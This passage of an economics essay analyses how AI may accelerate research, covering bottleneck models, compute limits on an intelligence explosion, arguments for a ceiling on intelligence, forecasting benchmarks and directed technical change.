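These multiples describe the pace immediately after the change. If φ is below 1, as studies of economic growth and of computer chips suggest, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, and some of the acceleration fades. Bottlenecks apply within each field and again when the economy combines the results of fast and slow fields, so a tenfold acceleration in software research would speed up growth in living standards by much less than tenfold. Still, even a modest increase in productivity growth compounds.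 Growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards by about 15 over 150 years, while growth of 2.6% multiplies them by nearly 50.

### Why a laboratory gains more than the economy

With the same one-third share and σ of 1/2, the economy-wide ceiling is only 1.5. The formulas differ because a laboratory can put the money it saves toward other inputs.

Suppose a laboratory spends $3 million a year, $1 million of it on tasks that AI suddenly does perfectly and for free. If the amount of everything else stayed the same, the laboratory would make progress 1.5 times as fast. It could also spread the spare $1 million over the remaining tasks, which used to get $2 million, and so buy 1.5 times as much of each. The two effects multiply, so progress would be 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) times as fast overall.

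This works only if the laboratory can hire more people and buy more equipment at the old prices. One laboratory can do that, and perhaps one small field can too. If every laboratory in the world tried it in the same year, salaries would rise and laboratories would wait longer for microscopes. With a fixed supply of scientists and instruments, the gain would fall back to 1.5. Jones defends the assumption by pointing out that research is only about 3% of the economy. That defence is reasonable over a decade or two but weaker in the short run, because people in other occupations can't retrain as electron microscopists in a year.

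### How strong the bottlenecks are

The figure of −1 for θ comes mainly from *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. According to Jones, they estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was negative in every field, with a median of about −1.

That evidence is broad, but it comes from differences among people. Ahmadpoor and Jones observed researchers of different ability working together, and a θ of −1 means that the weaker members affect the result more than the stronger ones do. A brilliant machine and an ordinary laboratory may not combine in the same way. Jones notes the difference in a footnote and argues that the same method of analysis applies. He also proposes testing this directly by taking a research problem, varying how well AI or people do each task, and measuring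 the effect on the result.

Amdahl's law in computer science is an exact case of θ = −1. It gives a program's overall speed as a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. If one step takes a third of the running time, making that step instantaneous makes the program run 1.5 times as fast. This calculation holds inputs fixed, so nothing saved on one step is used to speed up the others.

Jones's other evidence is historical. Computers took over floating-point arithmetic (calculation with decimal numbers) and do it many orders of magnitude better than people can. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026) said that his statistical software runs a regression on a million observations in seconds, while by hand it would take him a lifetime and he would get it wrong. Data analysis is a large part of what economists do, yet the arrival of this software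 doesn't look like a break in the history of economics. More recently, AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a hard problem and contributed to a Nobel Prize, but finding a protein's shape is one early step in developing a drug.

These cases make it very unlikely that θ is positive, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it is −2 or −1/2. If software perfected a third of economics, the speed-up in the table would be between 1.8 and 3.4 times, and nobody measures progress in economics well enough to tell those apart. Jones concedes in the talk that he doesn't know what the measure would be. The list of tasks may also not stay fixed. In a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall observes that computing transformed particle physics while people's share of the important tasks stayed high, and Jones adds that new tools may create new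 work for people.

Errors make the dependence stronger. A student who answers 98% of the questions correctly gets an excellent grade, but a rocket missing 2% of its parts doesn't fly. Benchmarks mostly average scores as an exam does, so they overstate how useful an unreliable system is in research. Where θ is low, researchers have to add checking tasks, and if only people can do them, checking becomes the weak link. Jones therefore thinks an AI's ability to verify its own work may be critical.

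### Mathematics and the laboratory sciences

The model predicts that AI will speed up research most in fields where people and computers do nearly all the work without physical inputs. Jones gives pure mathematics and software design as examples of such fields, and drug development and particle physics as examples of the opposite.

AI's progress in mathematics has matched the prediction. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The best score when that tier appeared in July 2025 was about 5%. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, which is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

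But mathematics differs from biology both in needing no laboratory and in having answers that a computer can check. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes much of the speed of AI in theoretical computer science to this checking. Researchers can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software then checks every step, so verification takes little effort. If this is right, history and much of economics would gain less than mathematics, because they need no physical inputs but have no easy way to check results. Jones's model can account for this by counting checking as a task, but then having few physical inputs doesn't by itself explain why a field moves fast.

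*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats mathematics as a preview of science in which search, execution and decisive checks all run at machine speed. In other fields, it predicts that the bottlenecks will shift to choosing what to pursue, getting physical evidence, validating results, and finding institutions that can take responsibility for them. Choosing what to pursue could slow mathematics too, because even if a machine proves thousands of theorems, someone still has to decide which ones matter.

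Patterns of use are consistent with the model. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, analyses 207,000 research sessions. According to a Chinese article on the report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the research sessions on Claude Code. Claude Code is a programming tool, so computer scientists would be expected to be overrepresented whatever the value of θ.

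The same article quotes estimates of how much AI could speed up research. If scientists used AI for everything it can already do, it would take over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a new project, with a median of 38%. Research output would roughly double in statistics (2.02 times) and computer science (1.96 times), and complete automation would increase it sixteenfold. These speed-ups look like scenarios calculated with a model like Jones's, because his formula gives exactly sixteen at θ = −1 when a quarter of the budget stays untouched. If so, they can't be used as evidence for the model.

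*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time into more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu. The researchers also reported a substantial need to check what AI produces.

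Seven hours is 17.5% of a 40-hour week, or about 12% of a research budget if salaries take two thirds of it. By Jones's formula with θ = −1, that raises the pace by at most 28%. The backlog suggests the actual gain could be smaller, because ideas have become easy to produce while experiments still take considerable time and effort. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a Scientific American article on the study, Hall reports that AI helps less in the laboratory than elsewhere. Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

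Some caution is warranted because the scientists estimated their own savings, and a longer list of untested ideas can also mean that the ideas are worse. More than half of the scientists didn't report a growing backlog, which a testing bottleneck alone doesn't explain.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work needed more expertise. In a companion survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the sample probably included few sceptics. In Jones's terms, AI may be making reading and writing very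 fast while much of the budget stays in u.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) complicates the ranking of fields by finding the clearest AI breakthroughs in areas with good existing data, including structural biology, chemistry and materials science, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. Laboratory sciences can evidently gain a lot from AI at particular steps. Google DeepMind's GNoME, which Jones discusses in his talk, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were previously known, but researchers still have to make these candidates and find out what they are good for. Stanford HAI calls experimental validation expensive and time-consuming, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls how to validate AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

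### AI research as a test case

AI research should be near the top of Jones's ranking because its raw material is code, its experiments are programs, and its results are numbers. But it needs one expensive physical input, computing power (or "compute"). AI companies have also gone further than anyone else in handing their own work to AI.

The evidence from two of those companies conflicts. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress that month, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI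 Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

Both could be right, because the companies may differ in how much they delegate and they measured different things. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to automate and observe. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the result depends on it. Google DeepMind's position also shifted quickly. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind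 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Even the higher estimate is consistent with strong bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, collects earlier figures from Anthropic. The company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an April 2026 survey, staff estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. METR estimates a twofold gain in the pace of progress itself. The periods and methods differ, but the gains are smaller on measures closer to what the company is trying to produce.

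### Whether compute holds AI research back

If AI could replace human AI researchers completely, a company could run as many automated researchers as its computers allowed. Better algorithms would let it run more of them, and they would find still better algorithms. This loop might produce an explosion in capabilities without new hardware, or it might stall because the researchers all needed the same computers for their experiments. Which happens depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

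*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, bases its two conflicting estimates of this σ on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over those years. The more a company responds by raising its ratio of compute to staff, the higher σ is. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, well above one.

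They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments as the second input. This may be closer to what researchers need, because as the best models grow, experiments must grow too to be informative about them. Each such experiment got more expensive even as compute got cheaper. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative values. At σ = 0, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

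The argument about an explosion depends on this choice. Here φ has the same meaning as in Jones's model, and λ (lambda, at most 1) measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If σ is above 1, an explosion without new hardware requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which earlier estimates leave open. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, so an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ did exceed 1, a constant team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion eventually, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

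There are sensible arguments for each version. Good researchers can save compute by designing experiments carefully and trying ideas on small models first, which favours substitution. But they eventually have to test ideas at scale. Whitfill and Wu note that their baseline has better data. They also note that if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

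The data can't settle the matter, so the near-zero estimate deserves less weight than the argument behind it. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They admit that this comes close to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second regression, so the close fit there is partly built in. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but a ratio of research to training compute that could be one to three or nine to one is a poor basis for a result about experiments.

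### Human, compute and data limits on self-improvement

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask, without choosing a production function, how much a slightly better model improves the next one. This feedback loop could weaken at several points.

Human labour is one of the limits on what intelligence can produce in research. AI may help with most of the work but lack "taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. This gap appears to be narrowing. When Anthropic compared Claude's AI research decisions with those of human researchers, the 2025 models did better half the time and the April 2026 model did better 64% of the time.

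Compute can limit the loop at three points: running experiments, running the AI researchers, and training the final model. Training can be a limit because some algorithms help only in large training runs. In the extreme case, if a company stopped adding compute, better algorithms would eventually add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite work showing that algorithmic progress has so far been greater at large scale.

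Data is the most disputed of the limits. One researcher argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data, while another group finds that algorithms have mostly helped by getting more out of the same data.

Uneven progress inside AI research could produce spurts instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which needs compute, and AI is good at improving only one. Once that process needs almost no compute, the other uses nearly all of the total, and improving the first any further barely helps. Some parts of training are also close to a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips uses 50% of their capacity, no amount of intelligence can more than double that.

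Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how strong the loop must be to accelerate without growth in outside inputs. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, gaining one point took roughly 15% more compute or algorithmic efficiency, and algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. So each point has to make research about 15% more productive, or the loop gradually weakens.

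They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%, by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. The fourfold gain is probably too high, so the true average is probably lower. But the effect was growing over that period, so the latest models could be well above the average. METR's finding of a doubled pace, two months later, doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold either, because the threshold applies to a company whose compute and staff have stopped growing, and Anthropic's are still growing.

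## Arguments that more intelligence adds less and less

The models so far assume that machines can become far better at the tasks they do, and the question is how much the remaining tasks limit output. Some writers doubt that machines can improve that much. They think intelligence has a ceiling, so even a perfect reasoner would do little better than a capable person. Many essays mix this claim with a different one, that a lack of other inputs, such as data, equipment or political consent, limits what intelligence can produce.

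The two claims have different implications when the other inputs grow. In the two-input formula with σ at one half, a hundred units of intelligence and one unit of data give an output of 1.98, and raising data to a hundred units lifts output to 100. If intelligence can't exceed 1.2 units, the same hundredfold increase in data lifts output only from 1.09 to 2.37. So if intelligence is limited only by a shortage of other inputs, it becomes more valuable as people build instruments and collect data. If it has a ceiling near the human level, better instruments help people about as much as they help machines.

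### Facts that thinking can't supply

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he argues that nobody could work out how to cure cancer or slow ageing by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because doing so takes facts that nobody has recorded yet. Researchers have to get those facts from experiments, which take time because living cells react at their own pace. In his view, simulations can't remove the wait, because a simulation runs faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and researchers still have to check it against the real thing. Kelly writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

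Kelly's premise about missing facts is too strong, because existing records contain more than people have found in them. Amodei's 2024 essay gives the example of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The premise about simulation is also too strong, because an incomplete model may be good enough. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without following each atom as the protein folds. Kelly accepts that simulations help researchers narrow down their options, and he expects AI to speed up discovery significantly. His remaining premise, that experiments take time, is sound, but Amodei agrees with it. Kelly's argument is therefore strong against the expectation of cures within days, but it doesn't rule out a tenfold acceleration.

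The investor Clifford Sosin makes a more careful version of this argument in his essay "Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That", which Sébastien summarises in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*. Sosin starts from the idea that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts. Coding, mathematics and law have consistent rules, so reasoning alone can solve problems in them. Biology, materials and economies are complex systems, where the known facts are a poor guide to what lies between them. A smarter reasoner fills gaps faster where the rules are consistent but doesn't produce new facts about complex systems. Sosin still expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, though not overnight.

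His conclusion holds for a reasoner that can only think, but one that can choose experiments can obtain new facts, and a good one needs fewer experiments to get them. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds is active, and a single test can show whether a mixture contains it. Testing the compounds one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, takes ten, about a fiftieth as many. No reasoner can guarantee finding the active compound in fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 possibilities.

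Savings this large are rare in real laboratories, because compounds interact in mixtures and many questions can't be divided in half. Still, this kind of saving is the core of Amodei's reply to arguments like Sosin's. He has in mind an AI that designs and runs experiments, and he objects to treating it as a tool for analysing data other people have collected.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, but denies that a lack of intelligence is what holds growth back. He points out that humanity already has more cognitive ability than at any time in its history. He argues that growth depends on making physical objects, which takes repeated trial and failure that no superintelligence could replace with simulation. Politics also gets in the way, for instance when people know what a good water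 system for their city looks like but can't get one built.

Having more of something than ever doesn't make it plentiful; the world has more steel than ever, and builders still pay for it. What people pay for an input is a better guide to how much a little more of it would add. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns about a third of GDP. If so, 1% more of it would raise output by about 0.33%, which makes it one of the most valuable inputs at the margin. Fukuyama's argument is stronger for very large increases. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, infinite productivity in cognitive work raised GDP by less than a fifth. But that limit comes from the other inputs, as do all the obstacles Fukuyama lists, and it would apply even if machines could reason immeasurably better than people.

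### A ceiling on reasoning itself

Kelly does make one argument for a true ceiling on intelligence. He argues that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity are finite as far as science knows, so intelligence is probably finite too, and he asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit. But a finite limit could still be far above human intelligence, just as the speed of light is about 30 million times the speed of a sprinter.

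François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, gives a reason to think the limit is close. In posts from March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder, where more polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly a sphere. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answered an earlier essay in which he called an intelligence explosion impossible.

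The argument has four steps:

- Intelligence is a measure of how efficiently a reasoner turns what it has into results.
- Such a ratio has a best possible value.
- The smartest people haven't reached that value, but they are close enough that further gains would be small.
- Machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but people can get most of these from tools.

The first two steps are reasonable. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell calls Chollet's post mostly wrong but agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height. There must also be a best possible use of any fixed set of data, because nobody can extract information that the data doesn't contain.

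The third step is the weak one, since Chollet doesn't measure how close people are to making the best possible use of the information they have. Mathematics is a good place to check, because a proof needs no new data. Noahpinion reports that in mid-2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. They already had all the information they needed, so at least in this field people were some way from the best possible use of it. The Riemann hypothesis is a less clear case. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude announced a proof that extends to a more general form of the hypothesis. A separate proof of that general form, made without AI, was announced the same day.

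Chollet could reply that the machines succeeded through speed and memory, and that their conversion ratio is no better than a good mathematician's. The ceiling on intelligence would then stand, but it would matter less. If speed and memory can answer a question that people failed to answer for 87 years, output can keep rising after intelligence, in this narrow sense, has stopped. The argument would then depend on the fourth step, but mathematicians had computers for most of those 87 years without answering the question.

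Smith had earlier suggested a more limited version, in which people may be close to the best possible at a few things, such as forming judgments from sparse data, and far from it at others. Smith writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart, normal person when discussing where to have lunch. A limit that varies by task is much easier to believe than a single limit. It also suggests a different explanation, which is that more thought doesn't improve the answers to some questions.

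### Chaos and irreducible error

In a chaotic system, such as Amodei's three orbiting bodies, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Suppose they grow tenfold in every period, and a forecast is useless once its error reaches 1. If the first measurement is off by 0.001, the forecast lasts three periods. Measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only three more. In general:

Useful periods = log₁₀(1/initial error)

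In a chaotic system, a better reasoner can get more out of each measurement, but it can't change how fast errors grow. More data hardly helps either, so chaos differs from an ordinary shortage of data. If errors grow tenfold over a given period, then to forecast one more period ahead, the measurements must be ten times as precise.

Even in a chaotic system, averages can be predictable when individual paths aren't. A climatologist in Europe, for example, can be sure that July will be warmer than January. Chaos also limits control much less than prediction where people can measure and act quickly enough, because they don't need long forecasts. If an engineer measures the same system every period and brings the error back to 0.001 each time, the error never exceeds 0.01.

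The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to human affairs in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, because people have always extended their abilities with technology. Human weaknesses such as slowness matter in chess but in few real tasks, and where they do matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools. They think many other tasks involve enough randomness to leave a high "irreducible error", and that trained people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

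Some forecasting error is irreducible, meaning that better reasoning can't remove it. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening given everything anyone knows today. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22. Perfect reasoning would lower the second forecaster's average by only 0.01, leaving the other 0.21.

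But 0.21 is the best possible average score only for a given amount of information. Suppose a good new poll moves the correct forecast to 90% three times out of four, and to 10% otherwise. The average score would then fall to 0.09. Much of what looks like pure chance may therefore be a shortage of data, which is one of the missing partners that limit what intelligence can produce.

In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), all ten chatbots predicted that the Democrats would win the US Senate when they could consult polls and betting markets. Without those sources, six predicted that the Republicans would keep it. This was one blogger's informal test of one election, but the result fits the calculation, since the models' reasoning ability was the same both times.

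The premise that people are near the limit is also hard to verify. Nobody can observe irreducible error directly. We can only see the score of the best forecaster so far, and a better forecaster would prove that some of the error had been avoidable. According to a reader's paraphrase, the AI Futures Project objects that people in every field have thought some genius had reached the limit of human potential, until a later one did better.

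### Forecasting in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that others can check. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of its best human forecasters, the Pros, and a team of the top ten AI bots answer the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The figures through summer 2026 come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026).

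| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots nearly caught up with the Pros in about a year. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot on the 99 shared questions, but by summer only four did.

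Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated how they would have done since.

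*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) criticises the part of ForecastBench that uses questions from prediction markets. The benchmark gives forecasters the market price, and by August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that reliably beat the price. A system could have matched the best of them by copying the price, so matching them on those questions is weak evidence of skill.

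Betting markets aren't at the limit of forecasting accuracy either. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts made the day before the election for 16 races. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was still undecided. With a Republican win there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. Sixteen races in one election are a small sample, and Good Judgment was grading its own forecasters. The comparison also included no AI forecasts, although elections were Narayanan and Kapoor's example.

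The prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with the best people without clearly passing them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, "already" is premature. But AI could match the best people now whether it is levelling off or still improving. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* proposed the right test in July 2026. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills as well, and if it far surpasses those forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably wrong. The post predicts that we will have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. The small improvement between spring and summer is well within the noise, so it doesn't show a plateau.

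Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, including forecasting, already looks doubtful. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, has changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says that people often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. De Neufville works with the company that built it, so he has an interest, but it is plausible that speed can make forecasts more accurate even when nobody needs a quick answer.

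### Copies and complex regularities

Smith's first reply in Noahpinion is that even if machines never became much more intelligent than a capable person, their owners could still run many copies of them. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, while a company can add machine minds by building data centres. For example, according to Astral Codex Ten, an AI superforecaster took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, whereas a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The AI's estimate was 7%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. The lower price means that people can get forecasts on thousands of questions that nobody would have paid a team to study.

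Copies are less useful when they all work on the same question. If each forecast has an error variance of v and any two errors have a correlation of c, the average of n forecasts has a variance of:

v × [c + (1 − c)/n]

Copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. If the correlation between their errors, c, is 0.5, averaging ten copies' forecasts reduces the variance of the error to 55% of its original value, and averaging unlimited copies reduces it only to 50%. Adding weaker forecasters can make the combined forecast less accurate. Wilson found that in the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the top ten alone.

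Copies working on separate tasks have no such limit of their own, which makes the ceiling argument much weaker. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine must be cheaper than a person to take over a task, but it needn't be better than the best person alive. Most of the model's automation would therefore still happen with a ceiling at the human level, and the copies would face the same shortages of data, equipment and institutions as any other plentiful intelligence.

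Smith also argues that machines could find patterns that people can't, without being more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication and made little progress. Language models then learned to produce fluent language, although nobody can write down the rules they follow. Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws", which are real and usable but too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. He suggests that economies, plasmas and turbulent air might have them too. People have to simplify what they know to share it with each other, while a computer can use a complicated pattern without simplifying it. Smith expects AI to pick up the unwritten know-how of factories in much the same way.

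If he is right, some of the error that now looks irreducible comes from patterns that are too complicated for people to find. Such patterns exist in at least one important domain, language, but that is little evidence of how common they are. Nobody can tell in advance whether a system people have failed to analyse is chaotic or merely complicated. Language was also an unusually favourable case, because people had already written down an enormous number of examples. For plasmas or turbulent air, someone would first have to make the measurements.

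## How scarce inputs are saved, replaced or bypassed

In the worked example, a hundred units of intelligence and one unit of data produced 1.98, and unlimited intelligence would have produced only 2. The example held fixed both the amount of data and the way people used it. But a laboratory that is short of measurements can build better instruments or learn more from each measurement. Relaxing a bottleneck means raising the ceiling on output in this way, so that the same amounts of the other inputs can produce more.

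### Four ways to raise the ceiling

People can use less of a scarce input for each unit of output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. People can also replace the input, as British mills did by switching to Indian cotton when the American Civil War cut off their usual supply. They can produce more of it, as gas companies did when they learned to extract gas from shale. Or they can redesign the process so that it no longer needs the input, as mobile phone networks do by connecting homes without running a copper wire to each one.

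To include these changes in the example, let B be the amount of work that each unit of data does:

Y = 1/(0.5/I + 0.5/(B × D))

So far B has been 1. With I at 100 and D at 1, raising B to 10 lifts output from 1.98 to 18.2 and the ceiling from 2 to 20. Raising I tenfold instead, with B still at 1, would lift output only from 1.980 to 1.998. Collecting ten times as much data has the same effect as raising B to 10, as does adding a perfect substitute equivalent to nine more units of data. A redesign that needed no data at all would remove the second term and raise output to 200. But redesigns usually bring needs of their own. Mobile networks, for example, need masts and radio spectrum.

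Saving data makes each unit of it more valuable in this example. Raising B to 10 increases the marginal product of data from 1.96 to 16.5, so users want more data. Computing shows the same pattern. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, even though each result needs far less computing than it used to.

The owners of intelligence gain even more in proportion. Their hundred units together earned about 0.02 before the improvement and earn 1.65 after it, about 84 times as much. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to pay for ways around a data shortage, even when they don't own the data.

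### Why scarcity attracts invention

In 1932 the economist John Hicks noted that when an input becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. They do so because using an input more efficiently raises output more when that input takes up a larger share of spending. In the example, data accounts for 99% of all spending before the improvement, so using data 1% more efficiently raises output by 0.99%, while 1% more intelligence raises it by 0.01%. An inventor who could achieve either for the same money would work on data.

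Economists use the term "directed technical change" for invention that responds to such incentives. Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) identifies two forces that steer it. The price effect draws inventors towards scarce inputs because they are expensive, while the market-size effect draws inventors towards plentiful ones because an improvement is worth more when people can apply it to more units.

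The reward for improving an input is proportional to its price multiplied by its quantity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether the price effect or the quantity effect is larger. The table still uses equal weights and assumes a hundred times as much intelligence as data.

| σ | Price of a unit of data, relative to a unit of intelligence | Reward for improving data, relative to improving intelligence |
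|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 100 times | Equal |
| 2 | 10 times | One tenth |

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, the price effect is stronger and inventors work on the scarce input. When σ is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger and they keep improving what is already plentiful. At 1 the two effects cancel out. So the incentive to work on a shortage is strongest where the shortage does the most harm. Coey uses this point in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* to object to models that spread new ideas across all tasks in a fixed pattern.

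The same logic may apply within a single job. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker who must spend time supervising an AI tool. The worker first adopts the tool where a little extra help would raise output most, which is often not where the worker spends the most time. As the tool improves, its use spreads from there.

An incentive doesn't guarantee an invention, however. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, the economist David Popp studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices and a better stock of existing knowledge both led to more energy-saving inventions. The response to prices was modest. His estimates imply a long-run elasticity of energy patents to energy prices of about 0.35, so a doubling of the price would raise patenting by about 27%.

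The supply of qualified inventors may limit how strongly invention responds to prices. Dugoua and Gerarden, in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, used changes in natural gas prices to study who invents clean electricity technologies. Most of the additional inventions came from people already working in the field, while newcomers responded less. AI that can do expert research could strengthen the response to prices if newcomers are held back by a lack of expertise, but it would help less if they lack laboratories or industry contacts.

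### Why the long run is more flexible

When the price of fuel doubles, an airline can cancel some flights, but each remaining flight needs almost as much fuel as before. Ten years later, the airline may have replaced half its fleet with more efficient aircraft, which manufacturers designed because fuel had become expensive. The elasticity of substitution between fuel and other inputs is therefore close to zero over a month and much higher over a decade.

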